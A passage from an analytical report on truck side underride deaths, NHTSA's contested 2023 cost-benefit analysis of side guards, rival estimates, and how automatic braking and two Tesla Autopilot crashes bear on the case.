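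Leaving out pile-ups makes sense when measuring how well a guard works, because a researcher needs to know what the guard could have changed. But it is a poor way to count deaths, because it treats every uncertain death as if it had not been an underride. If deaths are split between two-vehicle crashes and pile-ups in the same proportion as the crashes, 89 deaths in two-vehicle crashes imply about 111 in all.

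NHTSA also selected crashes by the point of impact, which FARS records as an hour on a clock face, with 12 o'clock at the front. NHTSA counted 2 to 4 o'clock and 8 to 10 o'clock as the sides of a truck. IIHS objected that a tractor-trailer is so long that crashes coded as 1, 5, 7 or 11 o'clock also look much more like side impacts than front or rear impacts. Including them raises the number of car occupants killed in truck side crashes by half, although a side guard would not have mattered in every case.

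IIHS tested NHTSA's criteria on 15 deaths that it had already traced to side underride, using the files of the 2001 to 2003 investigation. Only five met the criteria. In one of the excluded crashes, a car went backwards under the side of a trailer, killing the car's driver. The criteria excluded this crash because the car's first impact was at the rear and other vehicles were involved. In another, the front of a car went under the trailer near its middle, killing the car's driver, but FARS had recorded the truck's first impact at the front. A better underride code would not have added either crash to NHTSA's count, because other entries had already excluded them.

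NHTSA's estimate leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. According to IIHS, an average of 53 pedestrians and cyclists and 52 motorcyclists have died each year in crashes involving the side of a tractor-trailer. NTSB (2023), the federal accident investigator, criticised NHTSA for excluding these people and for ignoring single-unit trucks.

NHTSA had some grounds for leaving out pedestrians and cyclists. The 2021 infrastructure act told it to study crashes in which a trailer enters a car's passenger compartment, which excludes people on foot or on bicycles. The agency also said it had no evidence that a guard built to stop cars would protect them, because such guards generally sit higher off the ground than the lighter ones meant for cyclists. But if a guard did save some of them, NHTSA's analysis would not count those lives as a benefit.

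### The rival counts

Published figures range from 50 to 530 deaths a year, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Deaths a year | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| FARS, 2008–2017 | 50 | Car occupants in recorded side underrides; two-vehicle crashes with tractor-trailers |
| NHTSA, 2023 | 89 | The same, corrected for missed underrides |
| University of Michigan, 1977 | 195 | Side-underride deaths |
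| Brumbelow, 2012 | 530 | Car occupants in two-vehicle crashes into the side of any large truck, with or without underride |
| IIHS, 2017 | 301 | Car occupants in two-vehicle crashes into the side of a tractor-trailer in 2015, with or without underride |
| IIHS, 2023 | 159–217 | Car occupants in side underrides of semitrailers, with any number of vehicles |
| Hein, 2026 | 300 | About 200 car occupants, plus 100 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |

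NHTSA was right not to use the two largest figures as counts of underride deaths. *Potential benefits of underride guards in large truck side crashes* (2012), by IIHS engineer Matthew Brumbelow, estimated the most that side guards could achieve. Its figure of 530 deaths a year is an average for 2006 to 2008, and a fifth of the trucks were not tractor-trailers. IIHS published the other figure, 301, in a news release without reporting how many of the cars went under the trucks.

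The 2023 IIHS estimate is a more direct challenge to NHTSA's. In the 2001 to 2003 investigation, 38 car occupants had died in crashes involving the side of a tractor-trailer. Fifteen of these deaths resulted from side underride, and in 11 of the 15 the car went under ahead of the trailer's rear axle, where a guard would normally be. IIHS applied these shares to the 549 car occupants who died each year from 2017 to 2021 in crashes involving the side of a tractor-trailer:

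549 × 11/38 ≈ 159

549 × 15/38 ≈ 217

IIHS assumed that underride accounts for 29 to 39 percent of the deaths, less than the 53 percent NHTSA found. The IIHS total is higher only because it started with 549 deaths a year rather than 212. Much of the dispute is about which crashes to include, and more accurate coding of underride would not settle that.

From 2019 to 2021, an average of 308 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died each year in crashes where the first impact was at the side of a large truck. In *Cost-benefit analysis of side underride guards for new semitrailers*, which draws on several earlier studies, Hein estimates that about 100 of them went under the truck. Hein also concludes that the toll has barely changed in 45 years, because the Michigan estimate of 195 is close to today's figure of about 200 car occupants. But the two numbers come from different methods, so they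 are weak evidence that the toll has stayed the same.

In its 2024 report to Congress, NHTSA responded to the higher estimates by calling its own set of 2017 crashes "a census" and the results of earlier studies "anecdotal", because those studies had used samples without the proper statistical weights. This is a fair criticism of any estimate based on 38 deaths. Even if those deaths were a simple random sample, an estimate of 159 would be consistent with a true number anywhere from about 90 to 250.

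But a census removes only sampling uncertainty. NHTSA never received 15 of the 203 reports it asked for, which probably matters little. More importantly, a complete count of the crashes that meet NHTSA's criteria cannot show how many underrides don't meet them. Ten of the 15 deaths that IIHS checked did not, and although that sample is small too, it makes it unlikely that the criteria exclude only a few.

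The figure of 89 is therefore best treated as a low estimate for people in cars. Adjusting it for pile-ups and for the possibly unusual coding in 2017 gives about 140, not counting any of the crashes NHTSA excluded because of the point of impact. The figure of 200 is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker.

### Why the records miss joint failures

Most entries in a crash database describe a single fact, such as whether the driver wore a seat belt, whether the airbag deployed, or where each vehicle was damaged. These entries can all be correct for an underride without showing that it was one. A researcher studying belts will find a belted driver who died, and a researcher studying airbags will find an airbag that did not deploy. The common cause is the height of the trailer relative to the car, which is not a property of any single component. The data include it only if somebody has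 added an entry for it, which people usually do only for problems they already know about and consider important. NHTSA's defects office had a similar difficulty when it looked for a particular make of trailer with an unusual number of deaths. AI incident reports could have the same weakness if they record only which safeguard failed.

An officer whose crash report form had no underride field could still write in the narrative that the car was under the trailer. Most of the missing underrides that the 2017 review identified came from such narratives and from diagrams. But someone has to read them, and it took eight engineers to cover a single year.

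### Changes to the forms

Two of the four recommendations GAO made in 2019 were about data. GAO wanted NHTSA to tell police departments how to identify and record underrides, and to ask that a standard definition and an underride field be added to the Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria, a voluntary national template for state crash forms. The Transportation Department agreed to both.

NHTSA has since sent police a leaflet, *Safety Starts With Crash Data*, which defines an underride as a crash in which any part of a passenger vehicle slides under a larger truck or trailer. The agency asks officers to use the word "underride" for every such crash, even if their form has no field for it. This costs almost nothing and does not require states to change their forms, but it relies on officers remembering the leaflet at the scene of a fatal crash.

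The agency also corrected its 2017 file, planned more training for FARS analysts, and introduced a simpler underride entry starting with the 2021 data. The new entry covers every vehicle in a crash but no longer records whether the truck entered the passenger compartment. Analysts often could not tell, so dropping the question may make the rest of the entry more reliable. But Congress used that intrusion to define the crashes it asked NHTSA to study in 2021, so the new entry cannot identify them by itself.

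Changing the national template took longer. An expert panel revises it every four or five years, and at least 70 percent of the panel must support any new field. The sixth edition, which has an underride field, came out in January 2024, almost five years after GAO's recommendation. States do not have to adopt it, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many have. In GAO's October 2018 tally, the latest available, 34 of the 51 state forms had no specific field for underride.

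## How the cost-benefit calculation came out against side guards

NHTSA's 2023 cost-benefit analysis of requiring side guards started from its count of 89 deaths a year. The agency found that guards on one year's new trailers would cost about $1 billion over the trailers' lives and bring benefits worth $129 million to $166 million. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that a guard saves nobody when a car hits it at more than 40 mph.

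### Why agencies make the calculation

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules and to adopt a rule only after a "reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs. NHTSA cited this order as the reason for its side-guard calculation. The test is looser than the one in President Reagan's 1981 order, which required benefits to "outweigh" costs. The 1993 order also states that some benefits matter even though they are hard to quantify. White House staff review significant rules before publication and can send them back to the agency.

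Nobody can sue an agency for breaking the order, because it is only the president's instruction to the executive branch. But courts do enforce the Safety Act of 1966, which requires NHTSA to consider whether a standard is "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate" and how much it would reduce deaths and injuries. The act does not require benefits in dollars to exceed costs. In a 1983 case about airbags and automatic seat belts, the Supreme Court accepted that NHTSA should look at costs, but reminded the agency that Congress had put safety first.

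NHTSA acknowledged in its analysis that a negative cost-benefit result "does not preclude a specific course of action", since policy goals or uncertainty may outweigh it. According to *Cost-benefit analysis of side underride guards for new semitrailers*, the agency promised in 1979 to begin rulemaking if the evidence showed that side protection "could contribute significantly to safety", a test that did not mention cost.

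A negative result does make a rule harder to defend. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring cost when it decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate", a word that also appears in the Safety Act. Although the Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis, a trucking association challenging a side-guard rule could quote NHTSA's own finding that the guards would cost six to eight times the value of their benefits. President Trump added another obstacle in January 2025 when he ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one.

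### NHTSA's estimate, line by line

NHTSA judged that 19.9 percent of the 89 deaths happened at impact speeds of up to 40 mph, the highest speed at which the AngelWing had passed a test. It assumed that a guard would stop every car at those speeds, although the collision itself would still kill some people. An in-house study of frontal crashes put the risk of death at 6 percent when a car's speed changes by 40 mph. NHTSA took half of that, 3 percent, as the average for its range of speeds, which made the guard 97 percent effective. With guards on every trailer, the number of lives saved each year would be

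89 × 0.199 × 0.97 ≈ 17.2

The agency used the same method for serious injuries. It started with 409 a year, applied the same speed limit, and assumed that guards would prevent 85 percent of the remaining 81, or 69 injuries a year.

NHTSA priced the deaths using the value of a statistical life, the sum an agency assigns to preventing one expected death. Economists derive it mainly from the extra pay workers receive for riskier jobs. If 100,000 workers each accept $116 a year for an additional 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they receive $11.6 million for one expected death. The Transportation Department used that figure, in 2020 dollars. NHTSA added medical, legal and other costs, adjusted for overlap, and arrived at $11.9 million per death, of which $10.2 million was for lost quality of life. It valued a serious injury at about $2.0 million.

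The rule would cover only new trailers, so NHTSA compared costs and benefits over the lifetime of one year's production, which it estimated at 260,000 trailers. Those trailers would make up 3.9 percent of a fleet of 6.6 million, so the agency assigned them 3.9 percent of the fleet-wide benefits. That came to 0.7 lives saved and 2.7 serious injuries prevented a year, worth $13.5 million. Over an average trailer life of 15.25 years, the benefits total about $206 million.

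NHTSA then discounted the later years, since people generally value a benefit now more than the same benefit later. White House guidance called for rates of 3 and 7 percent. At 3 percent, a dollar of benefit ten years away counts as 74 cents, and at 7 percent as 51 cents. Discounting reduces the benefits of a safeguard like this one relative to its cost, because the owner buys the guard at the start and the benefits arrive over many years.

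NHTSA put the cost of a guard at $2,990 per trailer, which is the AngelWing's list price of $2,897 plus $93 for labour. The guard weighs 450 to 800 pounds depending on configuration, and the agency estimated that each extra 1,000 pounds raises a truck's fuel consumption by 1.1 percent.

| One year's new trailers, in millions of 2020 dollars | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 166 | 129 |
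| Guards and installation | 778 | 778 |
| Extra fuel | 245–426 | 195–340 |
| Total costs | 1,023–1,204 | 973–1,117 |
| Cost per equivalent life saved | 73.5–86.6 | 90.3–103.7 |

An "equivalent life" combines deaths and injuries, weighting each injury by its dollar value relative to that of a death. Since NHTSA valued a death at $11.9 million, guards would have to cost less than that per equivalent life saved for their benefits to exceed their costs. For a single trailer, the benefits came to about $640 at the 3 percent discount rate, and the costs came to between $3,930 and $4,630.

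In NHTSA's central case, the extra fuel alone costs more than the benefits are worth, so side guards would fail the test even if the hardware were free. The number of lives saved affects the result more than the price of the hardware does, although NHTSA named that price as the main reason.

### What the estimate left out

NHTSA left several costs out of its calculation because it had no data on them. Manufacturers might have to strengthen a trailer's beams, frame rails and floor to carry a guard. Guards could scrape on humped rail crossings and steep loading ramps, or get in the way at docks and ports. Operators often slide a trailer's rear axles forward or back to balance the load, and a braced guard might prevent that. The agency also left out repairs and the pollution from burning more fuel.

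NHTSA did estimate the cost of extra trips, in case heavier trailers could carry less cargo. If trucks had to drive 5 percent more miles, the additional fuel would cost $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, and all operating costs together would come to $10 billion to $15 billion. The agency called these operating-cost estimates "purely speculative", and its own evidence suggests that 5 percent is far too high. More than 90 percent of loaded tractor-trailers weigh under 73,000 pounds, well below the usual limit of 80,000. An 800-pound guard displaces about 2 percent of a full 40,000-pound payload. If a tenth of trips lost that much cargo, trucks would need to make about 0.2 percent more trips. Even that increase would cost $400 million to $600 million at NHTSA's rates, so leaving it out is a serious omission if many trucks run at the weight limit.

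NHTSA left out benefits too, including any for the pedestrians, cyclists and others missing from its count of deaths. It also left out any effect of automatic braking and similar systems, which could prevent some of the crashes even on trucks without guards. For the price of a guard, it used the list price of a product with hardly any buyers, though it accepted that a mandate would probably lower prices through competition and larger production runs.

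Regulators often overestimate what a rule will cost. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predictions with outcomes for 28 rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). The predicted total cost was too high for 14 and too low for three. NHTSA tested a 20 percent cut in the price of side guards, which would save about $150 million.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

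NHTSA varied its assumptions about the undercount of deaths, the price of guards and the distance trucks travel. In the case most favorable to guards, it multiplied recorded deaths by 2.55 instead of 1.78, assumed guards were 20 percent cheaper and used the lightest design. Costs still exceeded benefits by $634 million. NHTSA never varied the speed cut-off, which affects the result much more than any change it made to the benefits.

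NHTSA also seems to have scaled down the benefits incorrectly. It assumed that all side underrides involve the roughly 70 percent of trailers that could be fitted with a guard. The 260,000 new trailers are 5.6 percent of that group, but NHTSA divided by the whole fleet and got 3.9 percent. Elsewhere in the document, it used the smaller group to estimate how long trailers last. Correcting the share raises all the benefits by 43 percent.

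The table below applies other assumptions to NHTSA's model. The calculations are new, not the agency's, and assume that serious injuries rise in proportion to deaths. The results can be compared with costs of $1,023 million to $1,204 million.

| Assumption | Deaths a year that guards could affect | Benefits at 3%, $ million | With the trailer share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's central case | 18 | 166 | 237 |
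| 63% of the 89 deaths at or below 40 mph | 56 | 525 | 750 |
| No speed cut-off | 89 | 834 | 1,191 |
| No speed cut-off, and NHTSA's upper-bound undercount | 128 | 1,196 | 1,709 |
| 140 deaths in all, 63% at or below 40 mph | 88 | 826 | 1,180 |
| IIHS's 159–217 deaths, 63% at or below 40 mph | 100–137 | 940–1,280 | 1,340–1,830 |
| Ten times NHTSA's lives saved | 177 | 1,659 | 2,370 |

Removing the speed cut-off raises the benefits about fivefold, to $834 million, still less than the costs. Also adjusting for the upper-bound undercount makes the benefits roughly equal to the costs. This adjustment is doubtful because NHTSA found the larger undercount only among slower crashes, but the resulting 128 deaths a year is below the adjusted estimate of about 140.

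These two rows also favor guards, because they are calculated as if guards worked as well at 65 mph as at 35. A car travelling at 50 mph has 56 percent more energy than one at 40, and nobody has shown in a full-scale crash test that the AngelWing would hold at 50 mph. Even if it did, the frontal-crash study that NHTSA used puts the risk of death at 12 percent at 45 mph and 23 percent at 50.

On NHTSA's figures, raising the cut-off to 50 mph would still leave the benefits below the costs. Only 35 percent of the recorded side underrides with a reported travel speed happened at 50 mph or below. If guards worked at speeds up to 50 mph, they would save about 29 lives a year instead of 17, and the benefits would be about $280 million, or $400 million with the corrected trailer share. The result therefore depends more on how fast the cars were actually going than on whether the cut-off is 40 or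 50 mph.

NHTSA may also have overestimated the fuel costs. It assumed 3.3 million trucks when it estimated the size of the trailer fleet, but 2.1 million when it worked out how far each truck travels. Using 3.3 million both times would cut the estimated fuel cost by more than a third and reduce total costs to between about $930 million and $1.05 billion.

### The speed of the cars

NHTSA's engineers estimated impact speeds from posted limits, police narratives, signs of braking and witness interviews. Their figure of 19.9 percent is close to the share of deaths on roads with posted limits of 40 mph or less. In its 2024 report to Congress, NHTSA added that in most of the underrides the car was going well above the posted limit and showed no sign of braking.

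IIHS checked this kind of evidence by matching federal records of fatal frontal crashes to data from the cars' event data recorders, which store how much a vehicle's speed changes during a crash. In the recorder data, 63 percent of 82 deaths occurred at speed changes of 40 mph or less. The share at or below 40 mph was 29 percent by posted speed limit and 11 percent by police estimates of travel speed, which were available for only 27 deaths. Posted limits had no correlation with the recorded speed changes. In 89 percent of the cases with a police estimate, the recorded speed change was smaller than the estimated travel speed.

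This is good evidence that posted limits are a poor guide to crash severity, but it doesn't show that 63 percent of side-underride deaths happen at or below 40 mph. The recorders came from frontal crashes in general, including collisions between cars, and they measured the change in speed rather than the speed at impact. A car that hits an identical parked car at 60 mph slows by only about 30 mph, because the parked car moves. A car that hits a loaded trailer squarely at the same speed stops almost completely, so its recorder measures a much larger change.

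On the other hand, many cars hit trailers at an angle, so a guard would take away only part of their speed. People also die in underrides at speeds they would normally survive in a frontal crash, so a larger share of underride deaths should happen in slower crashes. The true figure could be well above 20 percent but still below 63 percent.

IIHS said that a rule could save "up to ten times" as many lives as NHTSA estimated, which would reverse the result (last row of the table). But this compares all of the 159 to 217 deaths that guards might address with NHTSA's 17 lives saved, without excluding crashes too fast for a guard to help. Later in the same letter, IIHS said more modestly that with a realistic limit on crash speed, a rule would be "close to the cost effectiveness threshold" for car occupants alone. The table supports this, because IIHS's death counts and the recorder data give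 benefits of $940 million to $1.28 billion, and more if NHTSA's trailer share is wrong.

### Hein's 2026 reanalysis

Eric Hein, who campaigns for side guards and whose son died in a side underride, published a competing model in *Cost-benefit analysis of side underride guards for new semitrailers*. In all nine of its cases, the benefits of guards exceeded the costs, by $137 million to $2.8 billion for one year's new trailers.

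| | NHTSA, 2023 | Hein, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved a year with guards on all trailers | 17.2 | 50, 100 or 150 |
| Serious injuries prevented a year | 69 | 50, 100 or 150 |
| Value of a death | $11.9 million | $13.7 million |
| Value of a serious injury | $2.0 million | $8.12 million |
| New trailers as a share of the fleet | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2% |
| Cost of a guard, installed | $2,990 | $1,500, $2,500 or $4,500 |

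The most important difference is the number of lives saved, which Hein did not calculate from crash data. He chose scenarios of 50, 100 and 150 with reference to earlier studies. These are not absurd, since 63 percent of NHTSA's own 89 deaths would be 56, but the model only shows what follows if guards save that many people. With NHTSA's figures of 17.2 lives saved, 69 injuries prevented and $2.0 million per injury, Hein's method gives benefits of about $390 million, which is less than the cheapest of his three options costs.

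Two of Hein's assumptions about serious injuries nearly cancel out. His value of $8.12 million per injury looks inflated, because it is the value for the most severe category of survivable injury, and NHTSA found that about three-quarters of the serious injuries in these crashes were in a much less severe category. But he also assumed only one serious injury for each death prevented, while NHTSA's figures imply four. Four injuries at $2.0 million each are worth about the same as one at $8.12 million.

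Hein's assumption about fuel favours guards. In the $2,500 and $4,500 cases, the guard comes with an aerodynamic skirt, and he assumed that the skirt's fuel savings offset the extra fuel needed to carry the guard. But a trailer owner can buy a skirt without a guard, as many already do, so the guard's weight still adds to fuel use. On Hein's figures, 500-pound guards would add $269 million in fuel costs. Including that would turn his smallest gain, $137 million, into a loss of $132 million, while the other eight cases would still show a gain.

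The share of the benefit that Hein assigns to each year's new trailers probably also errs in his favour. If new trailers only replace the ones that wear out, that share multiplied by a trailer's life should come to about 100 percent. Hein's figures give 119 percent and NHTSA's give 60 percent, so Hein's share is probably too high and NHTSA's too low. Hein's 2 percent discount rate comes from 2023 White House guidance, which the Trump administration revoked in 2025.

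Hein also ran 10,000 simulations of each scenario for the $2,500 guard, and every one showed a net benefit. That result was guaranteed because the simulations varied the assumed number of crashes that guards could affect, and the guards' effectiveness, by at most 15 percent each. In the lowest scenario, with the least favorable values, guards would still prevent about 36 deaths and 36 injuries, and the break-even point was 24 of each.

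The paper's background section has two problems, though neither enters the cost-benefit calculation. Hein writes that "nearly 80 percent" of recorded side-underride deaths, 966 of 1,415, happened on interstates and other main highways, but 966 is 68 percent of 1,415. He also notes that cars and trucks on such roads differ in average speed by only 2.8 mph. That difference matters little when a car hits a trailer crossing its path, and 43 percent of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed were at intersections.

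Some of Hein's criticisms of NHTSA would make little difference to the result. He says the agency overstated annual trailer production by nearly 20 percent, but that raises costs and benefits by the same proportion. He also objects to the agency's outdated value of a statistical life. The newer figure is 18 percent higher, but part of the increase is inflation, which also raises the cost of guards and fuel. His complaint that NHTSA published the analysis without peer review is more serious, since an outside reviewer might have noticed the mismatched trailer numbers.

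### Was NHTSA right?

NHTSA had good reasons for caution. Its evidence that guards work came from two crash tests of a single product. A regulator that imposes costs of $1 billion a year needs better evidence, and a court would ask for it. With NHTSA's count of deaths and its trailer share, even a guard that worked at every speed would not cover its costs. Several of the costs left out of the estimate could also be large. The agency listed its main omissions, including benefits at speeds above 40 mph, and asked the public for data on them.

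NHTSA defended the cut-off by citing its lack of data on higher speeds and adding that cars are crash-tested for occupant protection only up to 35 mph. But the lack of data doesn't show that guards have no benefit at higher speeds. In the model, guards save 97 percent of people at speeds up to 40 mph and none at 41, but a steel guard would not lose all its effect so abruptly. IIHS suggested assuming that the benefit falls gradually up to some higher speed. NHTSA could have done this with the frontal-crash study it was already using, and shown the result as one of its alternative cases.

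NHTSA was stricter with uncertain benefits than with uncertain costs. It declined to estimate benefits above 40 mph because they would be "purely speculative". It used the same words for the operating costs of extra trips, but published those costs anyway. NHTSA could also have obtained the missing data, since it commissions crash tests and employs crash investigators. IIHS urged it to test guards at higher speeds and to collect photographs and recorder data from real crashes.

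Plausible changes to the number of deaths, the speeds and the trailer share in NHTSA's calculation bring the benefits of side guards close to their costs, and somewhat larger changes make the benefits exceed the costs. Unmeasured costs could reverse that result. The calculation therefore does not show that guards cost six to eight times what they are worth. In 2023 the evidence was too thin to justify a rule on monetary grounds alone. It was also too thin to support NHTSA's statement that it was "confident" it had represented the affected deaths accurately.

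### The debate over cost-benefit analysis

Legal scholars and economists have argued for decades about whether agencies should use cost-benefit analysis to judge safety rules. Its best-known defender is Cass Sunstein, a law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations. In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018) and earlier books, he argues that people judge risk poorly by intuition, demanding action after a vivid accident while neglecting duller hazards that kill more people. In his view, adding up costs and lives makes officials check whether a popular measure does much good. Sunstein also stresses that the value of a statistical life is a price for small reductions in risk, not for any particular person.

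The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling made the opposing case in *Priceless* (2004). They object to pricing life and health at all, and doubt that workers' wages show what safety is worth, since many workers have little choice about the risks they take. They also object to discounting, which makes deaths prevented in the future count for less. More practically, they argue that analysts can usually find a price for equipment but often cannot measure the harm it would prevent, and tend to leave whatever they cannot measure out of the total.

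The criticism that cost-benefit analysis leaves out unmeasured harm fits the side guard calculation much better than criticisms of how it values a life or discounts future benefits. NHTSA excluded four-fifths of the deaths it had counted, on the ground that nobody had tested a guard at the speeds of those crashes. The criticism fits imperfectly, though, because NHTSA also left out costs it could not measure. A higher value of life would have made guards worthwhile on its own only at $73.5 million or more per death, over six times the official figure, and few people who object to that figure propose one so high. Discounting matters even less, since lowering the rate from 7 to 3 percent adds only $37 million to the benefits.

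Defenders of the method also point out that money spent on one safeguard can't be spent on another. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that shifting spending among 185 life-saving measures could save about 60,000 more Americans a year at no extra cost. The $1 billion for guards would save about 86 lives if spent on measures that just met NHTSA's benchmark of $11.9 million per life. Ackerman and Heinzerling replied to Tengs and Graham that many of the expensive measures had never taken effect, so there was no money to shift. Likewise, if NHTSA does not require guards, trucking companies keep the money and need not spend it on other safety measures.

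The weight the result should carry also depends on who pays. Sunstein considers the argument for cost-benefit analysis strongest when the people a rule protects also pay for it, because forcing them to buy safety for more than they think it is worth does not help them. He accepts that the argument is harder to make when others pay. Trucking companies would pay for side guards, even if they passed some of the cost on in freight prices. The motorists whom the guards would protect never agreed to the risk in return for higher pay or cheaper goods, and a rule could make them better off even if its total costs exceeded its benefits.

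When numbers are missing, Sunstein suggests break-even analysis, which means calculating how large the unknown benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Using NHTSA's figures for costs and injuries, guards on all trailers would have to save 106 to 125 lives a year to break even, or 74 to 87 with the trailer share corrected. If side underrides kill about 140 people in cars each year, the corrected figures mean that guards would have to save at least 53 to 62 percent of them. Crash tests at 45 and 50 mph, together with recorder data from cars that have hit trailers, would show whether that is realistic.

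## How one safeguard weakens the case for another

A side guard can save only people who would die despite other safeguards. NHTSA estimated that guards would save 17.2 lives a year, based on crashes from 2008 to 2017, when few cars had automatic emergency braking, a system that brakes a vehicle when its sensors predict a collision. If automatic braking prevented half of those crashes and changed nothing else, guards would save half as many lives at the same cost.

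### Credit for what the others leave

Suppose a hazard kills 100 people a year, and two independent safeguards would each prevent 60 percent of the deaths on their own. Together they would prevent 84, because the second safeguard would prevent only 60 percent of the 40 deaths that remain after the first, or 24. An analyst would therefore credit whichever safeguard is counted first with saving 60 lives and the other with saving 24.

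This way of counting is sound when the first safeguard is already in place, since nobody should pay twice to save the same life. It goes wrong when the first safeguard has only been promised. Suppose each safeguard has to save 30 lives to justify its cost. If officials assess each one on the assumption that the other will be adopted, each is credited with saving 24 lives and both fail. All 100 people die, although either safeguard would have passed if assessed by itself. AI developers can make the same mistake if they assess their safeguards one at a time.

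NHTSA lacked the data to subtract anything from the benefits of guards for driver assistance, and guards failed its test even without this deduction. But NHTSA listed driver assistance among the factors that would reduce the benefits further, and called it the "focal example" of an alternative to guards. In its advance notice, NHTSA asked the public for other engineering solutions, non-regulatory actions and advanced technologies. In June 2024 it told Congress that its new braking rule for cars "could prevent underride crashes and fatalities", but did not estimate how many.

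The American Trucking Associations also prefers preventing crashes to making them survivable. This is a defensible order of priorities for trucks in general. The front of the truck was the point of impact in 67 percent of fatal truck crashes in 2021, and NHTSA estimated in 2023 that automatic braking on heavy trucks would save 155 lives a year, about nine times its estimate for side guards.

A truck's automatic brakes respond to what is ahead of the truck, but in a side underride the car runs into the side of the trailer. The car's own automatic brakes could prevent the crash, and car buyers pay for those. In 1970, the trailer makers suggested that compact cars should be larger, which would also have put the cost on car buyers.

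### When braking makes guards more useful

Braking also slows cars in the crashes it fails to prevent. On a dry road, a car braking hard from 60 mph needs about 45 metres to stop. If the brakes come on only 25 metres from a trailer, the car hits it at about 40 mph, the AngelWing guard's tested limit. If they come on between 25 and 45 metres away, the car still crashes, but at a speed the guard can handle. Without any braking, the car hits at 60 mph, and in NHTSA's model the guard then has no benefit.

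NHTSA recognised that automatic braking might slow some faster crashes to below 40 mph and so increase the number of deaths that guards could prevent. It thought a net decrease in that number was more likely because the systems work mainly at lower speeds, but it had no data on the question. It mentioned only the decrease in the conclusion of its analysis.

A small extension of NHTSA's model covers both effects:

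lives saved by guards = 89 × (1 − a) × s × 0.97

Here a is the share of crashes that braking avoids, s is the share of the remaining crashes that happen at or below 40 mph, and 0.97 is the guard's effectiveness at those speeds. Without braking, a is 0 and s is 0.199, which gives the original 17.2 lives.

If braking avoids 80 percent of the crashes and the rest happen at the same speeds as before, guards save 89 × 0.2 × 0.199 × 0.97, or about 3.4 lives a year. If braking avoids only 30 percent but slows the others enough that half of them happen at or below 40 mph, guards save 89 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 30 lives a year.

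| Crashes that braking avoids | 19.9% of the rest at or below 40 mph | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 26 | 43 | 69 |
| 30% | 12 | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| 50% | 9 | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Braking makes guards more valuable when it slows more crashes into the guard's range than it removes from that range, which happens when s is greater than 0.199 / (1 − a). If braking avoids 30 percent of crashes, at least 28 percent of the rest must be at or below 40 mph. If it avoids half, at least 40 percent must be. Once braking avoids more than about 80 percent, guards lose value whatever happens to the speeds, but by then fewer than 18 of the 89 deaths are left.

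The worrying case is braking that works only at low speeds. If it prevented every crash at or below 40 mph and none of the faster ones, guards would save nobody in this model. An analyst would correctly report that guards added no benefit beyond braking, even though 71 people would still die each year. NHTSA has said that the systems work mainly at lower speeds, which suggests something close to this case, although the agency gave it as a reason to expect fewer underrides.

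Two weaknesses in the formula make guards look more valuable. First, it assumes that a slowed crash would still kill someone if the trailer had no guard. That is plausible at 35 mph, the speed at which the car in IIHS's skirt test lost part of its roof, but much less plausible at 15 mph. Second, it uses NHTSA's figure for the share of deaths that already happen at or below 40 mph, which is probably too low. If the true share is 40 percent and braking avoids half of the crashes, more than 80 percent of the remaining crashes would have to be at or below 40 mph for guards to save more lives than they would without braking.

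No published estimate of a exists for the sides of trailers. In its braking rule, NHTSA cited IIHS estimates that automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes by half and pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. In 2023, IIHS estimated a reduction of only 38 percent when the vehicle in front was a medium or heavy truck. All three figures are well below 80 percent, and the systems were built mainly for rear-end crashes.

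NHTSA found no sign of braking in most of the 2017 underrides, so a system that detected the trailer even a second before impact could have greatly reduced the speed of those crashes.

### Two Teslas that went under trailers

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. A truck turned left across the highway, and the car hit its trailer at 74 mph. The car passed underneath, which tore off the roof and killed Brown.

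The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2017 that Tesla had not designed the car's systems to identify a truck crossing its path, and that they did not identify this truck. Autopilot kept the car at the same speed, the collision warning gave no alert, and the emergency brakes never came on. The board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention, which it said came from relying too much on the automation. Either driver could have seen the other in time to act.

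NHTSA had closed its own investigation that January without finding a defect. It reasoned that automatic braking systems of the time were designed for rear-end collisions and should not have been expected to handle crossing traffic. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been more specific in 2016, saying that the radar ignored anything that looked like an overhead road sign so that the car would not brake unnecessarily.

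The second crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. Jeremy Banner switched on Autopilot in a Tesla Model 3 about ten seconds before the collision. A truck pulled out of a driveway and across the road, and the car went under its trailer at 69 mph, killing Banner. The NTSB found in 2020 that the car had not consistently detected or tracked the truck as a hazard. Again, the car gave no warning and did not brake automatically. The board faulted Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, which the company had not designed it for, and faulted NHTSA for having no way to check that carmakers built in adequate limits.

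These two crashes can't show how often braking fails, because no database records the times a car did brake for a trailer. Both cars are also old by 2026 standards. But the crashes show how a trailer's height can defeat more than one safeguard. The height puts the trailer above the car's bumper and, if Musk was right, can also make it look like a road sign to radar. Side underrides would then be overrepresented among the crashes that braking fails to prevent, and a figure for how well braking works in rear-end crashes would overstate how well it works in side underrides.

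Overreliance is a further problem. An attentive driver is a safeguard too, and in both cases the NTSB thought the automation had weakened it.

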